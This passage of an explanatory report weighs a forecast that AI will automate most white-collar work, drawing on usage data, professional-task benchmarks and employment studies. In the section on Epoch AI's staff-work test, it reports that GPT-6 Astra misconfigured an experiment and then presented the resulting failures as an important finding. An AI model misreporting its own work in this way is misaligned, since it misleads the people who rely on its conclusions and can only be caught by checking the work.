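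Kiran Tomlinson, the lead researcher, responded within weeks in a statement that Gizmodo printed. Tomlinson said the score showed where AI might change how work is done, "not take away or replace jobs", and that the research did not indicate that AI "can fully perform any single occupation". Windows Central added Tomlinson's comments on 29 July but kept the word "eliminate" in its headline.

On 21 August the Microsoft researchers published a longer reply, *Applicability vs. job displacement*. They wrote that they had drawn no conclusions about jobs being eliminated and had cautioned against doing so in the paper. They added that "a job is far more than the collection of tasks that make it up". Suleyman made much the same point on Decoder the following June, but seems not to have mentioned that researchers at his own company had already made it.

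The researchers had a stronger case than Suleyman because they had measured how useful a chatbot was, while he had predicted full automation, and because their warning came with the original paper, not months later. Some journalists still doubted both denials. Gizmodo observed that Microsoft would naturally want to play down its product's disruptive potential, and pointed to layoffs in fields such as coding. Futurism quoted the researchers' description of their score as "only a snapshot in time", but also quoted a chief executive who had laid off staff because of AI.

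The researchers had also made the misreading easy by ranking occupations. People look for their own occupation in a ranking, and a high position looks like bad news regardless of what the ranking measures.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which accompany its employment projections for 2025–35, draw partly on the Copilot study. According to TechInformed, the bureau warns that the categories do not separate automation from augmentation and should not be read as forecasts of worker replacement.

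### Anthropic's records of use

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, sorts conversations into automation and augmentation by how the user behaves. In automation, the user gives an instruction and takes the result, or sends it back with small corrections. In augmentation, the user works through the task with Claude, asks it to check something or tries to learn.

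Anthropic uses "automation" more loosely than Suleyman did in his prediction. It counts "translate this document" as automation, as well as "edit this email" followed by a request to make it more casual. A person still chose the document, wrote the instruction and decided what to do with the result. Anthropic's automation figures are therefore closer to an upper limit on full automation, at least for the conversations they cover.

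Use of Claude's consumer app is split roughly evenly between augmentation (52%) and automation (45%), according to the January 2026 report as cited in the zenvanriel (2026) blog post *Anthropic Economic Index Reveals How AI Reshapes Work*. Among companies that connect Claude directly to their own software, Anthropic classed 77% of uses as automation in its September 2025 report. Anthropic's March report (2026), which covers a week in February, found that this share had fallen sharply and that augmentation had also risen slightly in the app.

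The same report found that about 49% of jobs had seen at least a quarter of their tasks done with Claude, which is well short of "most". That 49% had barely changed since the previous report. It is also cumulative, so a task still counts once it has appeared often enough, even if most people in the occupation never use Claude for it. In the first edition of the index, in February 2025, Claude was used for at least a quarter of tasks in 36% of occupations, and for at least three quarters in only about 4%.

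In a separate paper from March 2026, Anthropic combined data from the index with the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues to estimate "observed exposure". A task counts only if a language model could in theory speed it up and people often use Claude for it at work. The measure gives augmentative use half the weight of automated use and weights each task by the time it takes. In computer and mathematical occupations, theoretical exposure was 94% but observed exposure was only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, and 30% of all workers scored zero.

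Fortune (2026) reported a similar gap in business, finance, management and legal work, where AI could in theory do most tasks but was used for only a fraction of them. Some of the gap may close as companies adopt AI more widely. Anthropic gives the example of authorising prescription refills, which a language model could plausibly speed up but which the company had never seen Claude do. Laws, checking requirements and old software can delay the use of AI for a task for years after a model is good enough to do it. The gap may also include tasks that the original raters wrongly thought AI could do.

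### Lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers

*AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent detailed figures for groups close to Suleyman's four occupations. The researchers, also at Microsoft, sampled about 175,000 requests to the paid workplace version of Copilot and its free tier from one week in February 2026, the week after the Financial Times interview. They estimate that at least 82% of use was for work. The table shows their results beside the 2024 applicability scores. The groups are broader than the occupations, so "financial services" includes many people who are not accountants.

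| Occupation | Applicability score, 2024 | Group in the 2026 data | Improving existing text | Asking for information | Writing new text or other content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 0.17 | Legal and compliance | 32% | 35% | 10% |
| Accountants | 0.23 | Financial services and analysis | 28% | 34% | 9% |
| Project managers | 0.24 | Program and product management | 28% | 30% | 12% |
| Marketers | 0.24 (specialists), 0.18 (managers) | Marketing and advertising | 35% | 26% | 15% |

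In all four groups, requests to improve text or provide information make up about 60% or more of the total. Both uses normally leave a person in charge of the task. A lawyer who asks Copilot to tighten a paragraph has already written it, and a project manager who asks it a question still has to act on the answer. Of the four groups, marketers ask for new content most often, which fits the common view that their work is easier to hand over, but it makes up only 15% of their requests.

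These percentages are shares of Copilot use, not of working time. If a lawyer sends Copilot three requests a month and one is for new text, the share for new text is 33%, but Copilot has almost no effect on the lawyer's job. The study doesn't report how many lawyers or accountants use the tool. For American employees in general, Counts and colleagues cite a 2025 Gallup poll in which 40% used AI at work at least a few times a year and 8% used it every day.

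Some core professional tasks are rare in Copilot use. Reconciling financial data and researching laws and precedents each made up less than half a percent of what users were trying to do, compared with 22% for editing documents. This is partly because accountants and lawyers are a small minority of Copilot's users, and they may also use specialised products for this work. The researchers estimated that 36.6% of the work in banking and 46.9% in consulting consists of activities missing from Copilot use, such as negotiating contracts. The rest of the work is not necessarily automated, since an activity counts as present if it makes up at least one conversation in 2,000.

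Anthropic gives representing clients in court as an example of a legal task that AI still cannot do. It also found that businesses in marketing and sales were building Claude into automated systems that research potential customers and draft cold emails. The share of such uses at least doubled in the three months to February 2026. For marketers, this is better evidence of full automation than anything in the Copilot table, because these systems can run with little human involvement, though they cover only a narrow part of what a marketing department does.

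### What workers expect AI to do

For the latest edition of the index, published in June, Anthropic (2026) also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own and how much they expected it to handle in 12 months. More than a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. The survey began in April 2026, so the 12 months end within Suleyman's forecast window.

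This survey comes closest to asking the people his prediction concerns whether it is right, and it gives him some support. A third of respondents agreed, which is a large share for a forecast that many commentators had dismissed as sales talk. But the other two thirds did not expect AI to manage most of their tasks, even though the sample leaned strongly towards enthusiasts. About 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 4% of Americans, and the company had left out infrequent users.

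Respondents were much calmer about their own jobs. Only 10% thought they were likely or very likely to lose them within a year, and 38% of that group, or about 4% of the whole sample, gave AI as the reason. Evidently, many respondents thought AI could do most of their tasks and still expected to keep their jobs. But over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job above 60%, which fits the earlier example of the law firm that keeps its partner and loses its associates.

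A wider survey suggests that most workers expect far less from AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found in October that just 5% of US workers thought AI would be able to do at least four fifths of their current work by 2030, compared with more than half of Anthropic's staff. Suleyman's prediction looks less unusual beside the views of people who build these systems. They may know more about what is coming, but they may also generalise from software engineering, where AI has advanced fastest.

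Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. AI company staff therefore seem to make the same inference from tasks to jobs that headline writers made in February.

### What the counts leave out

O*NET describes each occupation as a list of tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that this omits the "connecting glue" between tasks, such as remembering that a client who asks about one invoice is really worried about a merger. Project management consists largely of such work, so a high share of listed tasks may overstate how much of the job AI can do or already does. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their exposure analysis "would largely be invalidated" if task lists do not accurately represent how people work. That seems too pessimistic for bookkeeping, where the list comes close to describing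 the job, but more plausible for management.

Conversation records have a different weakness, because they don't show what happens after the conversation ends. A marketer may publish Claude's draft unchanged, rewrite it or throw it away, and the data look the same in each case. The records also don't reliably show who was asking. Just before the American filing deadline on 15 April, tax questions to Claude reached eight times their level on an average day in May. Some of these users must have been accountants, but many were presumably people doing their own taxes. If some of them would otherwise have paid an accountant, accountants lost work to AI without using it themselves.

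Records of chatbot conversations may also miss full automation as it spreads. If a company's accounting software uses AI to reconcile accounts overnight, that work won't appear in them. Anthropic has seen coding move from its app, where people work alongside Claude, to automated use through other software. A count based only on the app would have shown people and AI working together more, even as some of the work moved to systems with fewer people involved.

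Both kinds of study count tasks rather than jobs. Anthropic's researchers cite an earlier study that classed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to being moved abroad. Ten years later, employment in most of those jobs was still growing at a healthy rate.

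## Tests of AI on professional work

Usage records show what people ask AI to do, but not how well it does it. Researchers have therefore given AI the kind of work professionals are paid for and judged the results. AI already does well on short tasks with clear instructions, but much less well on whole projects or the everyday work of a real organisation. Whether Suleyman's forecast is on course depends a lot on which of these counts as a typical professional task.

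### Short tasks with clear instructions

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's test of AI on work from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. The AI gets a written request, sometimes with reference files, and has to produce something like a spreadsheet or a report. Experts compare its work with a human professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. In one task, the AI takes the role of an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and has to prepare a quote for a customer from a price list, following international health standards that it must look up.

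When the test came out in autumn 2025, the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality. By February 2026, the experts preferred the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in 60% of comparisons and called a tie in another 14%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review of three such tests for the research group Epoch AI. Models have improved a good deal since then, so the best score is probably higher now.

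The review came out the day after the Financial Times posted its video of Suleyman. When he predicted that AI would reach "human-level performance" on most tasks, it had already done so on this test. His forecast was bold only if he meant work that is harder to delegate to AI than the tasks in the test.

Much professional work is harder to delegate to an AI than the tasks in GDPval. Each task gives the AI everything it needs and nothing else, and the AI answers once, without asking the client what they meant. An accountant may first have to find out which of three versions of a spreadsheet is current. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the public tasks are set in a period that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write when the AI can look up what happened.

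### Legal and financial work

GDPval's 44 occupations include three of the four that Suleyman named: lawyers, accountants and auditors, and project management specialists. But with only 30 tasks per occupation, it can't precisely measure AI's performance in any one of them. If AI matched the expert on 22 of the 30 accounting tasks, or 73%, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points.

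A more demanding test, APEX-Agents, covers corporate law, investment banking and management consulting. Professionals in these fields wrote its 480 tasks for the company Mercor, and each task takes an expert about two hours. The AI works in folders of files, many of them about other clients or unfinished projects. In one legal task, it must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data as European law defines it, and the folders also contain privacy laws from outside Europe. A language model checks each answer against a list of facts the answer should contain.

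The best score in February 2026 was 30%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This probably understates how well AI would have done on ordinary legal work, because the test's makers used language models to make the tasks harder. Brand and Burnham suspect that the test's software also lowered the scores, by giving the models 79 tools to manage when they might have done better just writing code.

One of the banking tasks is to value the payments to shareholders if a company converts into a property investment trust. This is fairly close to what some accountants do, but it is very different from reconciling a small firm's ledger, and none of these scores is much evidence of how well AI can do routine bookkeeping.

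In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) introduced a newer test in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, with 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law and finance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall. The researchers criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They argue that tests should concentrate on the fields where the best models will matter most, since many tasks are not worth the cost of running such a model. That is a sensible way to track the best models, but a forecast about "most" white-collar tasks has to cover dull, low-value tasks too.

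### Whole projects

Freelance work is a stricter test because a client has already paid for it. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected projects that freelancers had completed on the website Upwork. The 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost the client about $600. Most involve design, video, architecture, audio or other work that people can judge by looking or listening, so the index covers very little of what lawyers and accountants do. It covers more of the work that marketers commission, such as a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

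The AI receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. At the launch in October 2025, the best system met this standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger models have come out since.

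Part of the rise came from better test conditions. The early systems had an hour per project and little of the right software installed. The later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI that criticised the work until it approved the result or the system reached its spending limit. These changes make the newer score a better measure of what AI can do, but they also make the models appear to have improved faster than they did.

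Even the improved work often fails on close inspection. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were not up to professional standard. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

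### What a score of 65% means

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether AI could do the work of Epoch's own staff. Six models each attempted 11 tasks, which included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much background as a new employee. Each model got one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch's researchers then graded the work against a rubric of requirements they would expect a colleague's work to meet.

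Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65% on the rubric. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call this "still a failed task". Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had handed it in.

To see why the two percentages can differ so much, suppose an AI is given ten tasks with 20 requirements each and meets 130 of the 200 requirements, or 65%.

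| How the AI's 130 successes are spread | Tasks that meet every requirement |
|---|---|
| 13 of 20 on every task | 0 of 10 |
| All 20 on three tasks, 10 on each of the other seven | 3 of 10 |
| All 20 on six tasks, 10 in total on the other four | 6 of 10 |

An AI could get the same average whether it fully automated none of the tasks or as many as six. Epoch's results resemble the top row. Like a count of tasks, the percentage is a poor measure of working time, because the AI may be meeting the easy requirements.

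Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry, reports both average scores and pass rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader, has an average score of 77.4% but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra scores 73.1% and passes 42.6%. Someone could reasonably cite the average scores to claim that AI does most of this work, but the pass rates show that it finishes fewer than half of the tasks properly.

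The models Epoch tested failed mostly where the work needed judgement. They coded and analysed data well and could suggest promising research directions, but they struggled to turn those directions into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra let the models it was testing produce so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to copy, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the chart was hard to read.

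The mistake in the experiment is more worrying than the cluttered chart, which is obvious at a glance. A manager who read only GPT-6 Astra's conclusions might well have believed them, and would have had to check the settings to find the mistake.

Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. If the 11 tasks are the ones left after that removal, AI met the standard on one task in 12 (8%), far from "most". Epoch is a small research organisation, and its work may be harder to automate than an ordinary office's. But its staff know what they would accept from a colleague, which the makers of larger tests have to guess. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with those two models and four others,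 and again none met the standard.

### Why the scores differ

The table compares five of the tests. The percentages measure different things, so it is not a ranking.

| Test | Average human time per task | What the AI receives | Standard | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Only what it needs | Experts rate it as good as a professional's work, or better | 74% (February 2026) |
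| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Relevant files mixed with irrelevant ones | Contains the required facts | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | Only what it needs | As good as the work the client paid for | 15.8% (mid-2026) |
| Epoch AI's own work | Not reported | About what a new employee gets | Meets all the requirements for staff | 65% of the requirements (October 2026) |
| MIT FutureTech | About 1.5 hours | A text-based task | Minimally sufficient | Above 70% (third quarter of 2025) |

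For the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, the kind of work seems to matter more than the hours it takes. AI does no worse on projects that took people longer, and perhaps slightly better. The Center for AI Safety points out that current models can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but cannot reliably transcribe music or try out a video game as it runs. Length probably accounts for some of the gap between the scores on these projects and on GDPval, but APEX-Agents has much shorter tasks than GDPval and a much lower score.

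GDPval tasks take seven hours on average, but *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for the 220 public tasks. Most of the tasks behind a GDPval score are therefore much smaller than a week of an auditor's work. The paper also introduces 83 new tasks with a median of four hours and six reference files, compared with one file for GDPval.

Missing context also makes a task harder. In APEX-Agents, the AI has to work out which documents matter, which may be one reason it scores lower there than in GDPval. None of the tests comes close to covering what a lawyer knows after ten years with the same client, such as which risks the client will tolerate and which director has to approve a contract. Some of this could go into a file for the AI to read, but someone would have to write it down first.

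An AI's score depends partly on the standard its work must meet. A tax memo might be usable after some editing but worse than an experienced accountant's and unfit to send to a client. It would pass a test of minimal quality but fail a test against expert work and a test of whether it was ready for a client. GDPval compares AI work with human work, so AI can win by beating a mediocre human answer, even if no client would accept either one.

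Checking takes time as well. Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to write a memo and one hour to check an AI's draft, and rewrites the memo from scratch whenever the draft fails. If the AI succeeds a proportion *p* of the time, the average memo takes

1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 hours.

At a success rate of 74%, GDPval's top score, the lawyer spends about two hours per memo and saves half the time. At 30%, the lawyer saves 12 minutes. At 15.8%, the average rises to about four hours and 22 minutes, which is longer than the memo would take without the AI. The example shows how an AI can succeed fairly often and still save no time, though the rates come from different kinds of work and lawyers often repair a bad draft instead of discarding it.

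The 74% case is not full automation either, because the lawyer still reads every memo. Without the lawyer, 26 of every 100 memos sent to clients would be bad. For full automation, the AI has to succeed so often that nobody needs to check, or a machine has to do the checking.

AI is not yet good at checking complex work. The Center for AI Safety's AI judge for the freelance projects passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.25%. To spot the fake bathroom picture, a judge would have had to open the 3D file and look at it, and operating professional software is one of the things current models do worst. An AI judge can therefore miss the same problems as the AI that did the work.

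The cost of running the AI can also be an obstacle. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, a quarter of what the average client had paid a freelancer. If all 240 projects used the full amount, each of the 38 successful ones would cost about $950, which is more than that average. Prices for a given level of AI ability tend to fall, so this obstacle may not last.

### How fast AI is improving

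*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of workplace tasks, tested whether AI suddenly masters narrow sets of tasks (a crashing wave) or gradually improves at many tasks at once (a rising tide). The researchers, from MIT's FutureTech group, used more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O*NET that a language model could plausibly attempt. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of the results. The researchers found steady improvement almost everywhere and little evidence of crashing waves.

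On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect models to succeed at most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030, at a "minimally sufficient" quality.

They give a date more than two years after Suleyman's deadline, but the two forecasts are closer than they look. If the rise from 60% to 70% continues along a curve that flattens towards 100%, the figure reaches about 83% in August 2027 and 92% at the start of 2030, which is within their range. This is a rough calculation from two rounded figures. Suleyman's weaker claim is that machines will be able to do most tasks, and 83% would meet it for text-based work.

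An 83% success rate would not satisfy the stronger claim that offices will have handed the tasks over. It could mean that AI always succeeds on 83 tasks in 100, or that it fails about one time in six on every task. In the second case, an employer can't leave any task unchecked. If AI improves like a tide, on many tasks at once, its failures are probably spread across them, which is closer to the second case. *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Neil Thompson, who directs the MIT group, expects gradual effects on most occupations because companies adopt AI more slowly than it improves. Large firms can also bear the fixed costs of installing AI more easily, so a big accounting firm may automate a task years before a small practice does.

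The freelance results have risen faster, and they show how unreliable extrapolation can be. The best score rose by 13 percentage points in about eight months. If it kept rising by the same number of points each month, it would reach about 39% in August 2027. If the odds of success kept multiplying at the same rate instead, it would reach about 86%. Both are defensible ways to extend the same two scores, but only the second result would count as "most".

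Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho made forecasts about particular tasks in February, after AI had failed every task Ho gave it. *How close is AI to taking my job* gives a 5% chance that AI could write a publishable article from supplied data by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by around late 2028 or early 2029. Ho thought moving a finished article from Google Docs onto two websites was only a little easier, with a 50% chance by mid-2028, because the AI had handled the footnotes badly. Ho counted a task as done only if the AI did it alone and Ho would want to use the result. Both 50% dates fall after Suleyman's deadline, but one person's forecasts about one job are weak evidence.

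Some of the evidence that critics used against Suleyman is out of date. Fortune's article on his prediction cited a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. That study's data came from February to June 2025, and METR began a second experiment in August with 57 developers, ten of them from the original study. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but neither result clearly differs from zero. The plausible range for the returning developers was from 38% less time to 9% more.

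METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people who benefit most from AI were avoiding the experiment. METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

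The 2025 slowdown is no longer good evidence about what AI does for programmers. It was also never a direct test of Suleyman's forecast of automation, because METR measured how quickly people worked with AI's help, which is augmentation. In a later METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that the abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

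### Whether the forecast is on course

Suleyman's weaker claim, about what machines can do, looks fairly likely to come true for short, text-based tasks. GDPval suggests that it already has for many of them. It is still uncertain whether the claim will come true by August 2027 for longer projects and work that depends on context.

The claim that most white-collar tasks will be fully automated in workplaces by then looks unlikely. In October the best models did not meet every requirement on any of Epoch's 11 tasks, and the newer models Hong tested in November also fell short. For Suleyman to be right, AI would have to become reliable enough within nine months for employers to stop checking most of its work, and employers would have to notice and reorganise around it. AI progress has often surprised sceptics, so this is not impossible, but none of these trends suggests it will happen.

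The tests are much less informative about jobs, because each one begins after someone has decided what needs doing and ends before anyone takes responsibility for the result. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with perfect scores on the tests they reviewed would mostly change how people work, with less time spent producing things and more spent planning, delegating and checking.

The Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring lost work, because a client paid a freelancer for each project in it. If AI can do a project acceptably for less, the freelancer may lose the whole commission, whereas an employed designer who loses one project usually has others. Epoch, which had partly automated its basic charts, was advertising for more staff in October, including in design.

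## What employment data show so far

Employment in the American occupations most exposed to AI has grown since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, though a little more slowly than in other occupations. The clearest change is that employers now hire people in their early twenties into these occupations less often. Economists disagree about how much AI is responsible, and most of their data end before or soon after Suleyman's February prediction.

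### Young workers in American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, which processes the pay of more than 26 million workers. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, and compares how employment in each group has changed for workers of different ages.

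The researchers found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Among 22- to 25-year-olds, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, the exposed occupations had 89 by the end and the others had 110. Since 89 is 19% less than 110, the researchers put young people's employment in exposed occupations 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the 19% figure is larger than the share of jobs that disappeared, which is about 11%.

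By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it has widened. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, although the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Canaries dashboard, updated monthly, shows faint signs of a similar pattern up to age 34.

The gap comes from a change in how many young people firms hire. The rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen since 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Base pay has barely moved, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office work.

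The way people use AI seems to matter too. Young people's employment fell in occupations where a large share of Claude use is automation, as Anthropic loosely defines it. There was no such pattern for young people in occupations where a large share is augmentation, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in those occupations. One possible reason is that AI is better at knowledge people can write down than at knowledge they pick up through practice. Newly qualified accountants, for example, have mostly the kind that can be written down.

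### Doubts about the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of AI, and several other explanations are possible. Education is probably the most serious. People in exposed occupations are more likely to have degrees, and the pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. Adjusting for each occupation's share of graduates halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 percentage points to nine. In the sample of firms that starts in 2021, the gap falls from 19 points to six, which is too small to tell apart from zero. But if AI is best at what universities teach, this adjustment also removes part of AI's effect, so neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted estimate is clearly right.

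The decline also began too early for ChatGPT to explain all of it. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, boomed during the pandemic and began to fall in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. It has dropped by about 30 points from its peak. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the boom, and the other 17 took it below its level in 2018 and 2019, which the end of the boom can't explain. With the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks causes other than AI probably account for the earlier decline.

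Critics have also pointed to interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022. The researchers replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that rates are a poor explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. In their August figures, the 18-point gap barely changes when they adjust for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. Their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may be a poor guide to law firms.

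Remote work is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll records and still found the link. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used job advertisements and online professional profiles.

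ADP's clients are also not typical of American employers. Few have under ten staff, and a high proportion of their workers are in exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13 points in the ADP sample but only two in the American Community Survey, a large official survey, where the true gap could easily be zero. The two sources agree much better on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in the ADP sample and 21 in the survey. Many lawyers, accountants and marketers work in these industries, so the mismatch matters less for judging Suleyman's prediction than for judging the whole economy.

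The researchers have become a little more cautious. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that their estimates within individual firms have become more sensitive to the choice of method since they improved their data, and acknowledges that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the gap AI has caused.

### Firms that adopted chatbots in Denmark

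If AI were replacing beginners, firms that use it should be hiring fewer of them than firms that do not. Researchers cannot check this in the ADP records, where firms are anonymous, but they can in Danish records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. The occupations include accountants, legal professionals and marketing professionals, but not project managers. The latest survey, from late 2024, covers 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, and the pay records run to December 2024.

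Humlum and Vestergaard compared how pay and hours had changed for chatbot users and for similar workers who did not use chatbots. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than the comparison group, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. After accounting for this, the researchers found that the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day. Accountants, legal professionals and marketers also showed no significant effect on earnings, though the margins of error for single occupations are wider.

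The results for employers are more relevant to the American dispute. Early-career employment in exposed occupations has also fallen in Denmark, but firms that adopted chatbots do not account for the decline. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had similar hiring, departures and employment levels to other workplaces, including for early-career workers.

People mostly spent the time they saved on other work. About 85% of users said they spent at least some of it on other tasks in their job, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. Some tasks were new. For example, legal professionals reported writing rules on AI use for their organisations. The task-based model predicts this when automation creates new work, at least for a time.

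*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the earlier version that Humlum and Vestergaard published in 2025, also reported minimal effects. It used the same two surveys, so the evidence in the update is no more recent. The records stop 14 months before Suleyman's interview, at a time when AI was much less able to work on its own.

Comparing users with non-users also misses any effect that AI has on both groups. If every firm hires fewer graduates because its managers expect AI to do the work soon, firms that use AI will look the same as firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such effects are large, partly because the 11 occupations have kept a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark. But that share includes workers of all ages, so it could stay steady even if work shifted from beginners to more experienced workers.

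### The mix of occupations

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, uses the government's monthly household survey to measure how quickly the mix of occupations across the whole American workforce has changed since ChatGPT came out. It compares this with the pace of change when computers and the internet spread. The measure is a dissimilarity index, which gives the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

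Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but the difference was small and began before AI was widely used at work. It found no visible relationship between exposure to AI and changes in employment or unemployment. The analysis covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, according to a co-author's article for the Brookings Institution. The lab has continued to update its figures, and Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported much the same conclusion in June 2026. People from highly exposed occupations were also not staying unemployed for longer.

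An index like this detects upheaval well but can easily miss smaller changes. If an occupation with 1% of all workers lost half its jobs and the people who left spread out across other occupations, the index would rise by only half a percentage point, even though the loss would be a disaster for the profession. If a firm replaced three junior accountants with one senior accountant and two sales staff, the index would record only two people changing occupation. The newsletter writer Dave Friedman argues that AI has changed work in ways such tools cannot detect, which may be true but is not evidence of job losses.

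### How the results fit together

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month | More and less exposed occupations, by age | November 2022 to June 2026 | A 19% shortfall at ages 22–25, nothing comparable for experienced workers |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces | Chatbot users and non-users, and their employers | Two years to December 2024 | No effect above 2% on average earnings or hours |
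| Yale Budget Lab | US household survey | Earlier periods of technological change | 33 months from November 2022, then updates | Slightly faster change, unrelated to exposure |

All three are consistent with little change in total employment. The fall among young workers does not contradict this, because they are a small group. People aged 22 to 25 held about 7% of the jobs in the ADP data in November 2022, and roughly 57% of them, or about 4% of all workers, were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. An 11% fall among these young workers reduces total employment by less than half a percent over three and a half years, which ordinary growth easily offsets.

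The main disagreement is over why beginners are struggling. Danish evidence suggests that a firm's own use of chatbots had little to do with it up to the end of 2024, which favours explanations that affect all firms, such as a general slowdown in hiring. Americans have been leaving and losing jobs less often, and low turnover is hardest on people who don't already have a job. But the American gap has kept growing since 2024, while AI has improved a great deal, and the Danish records don't cover that period. AI seems likely to explain some of the recent widening and less of the original decline, but no study has yet separated the two.

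### Official figures for the four occupations

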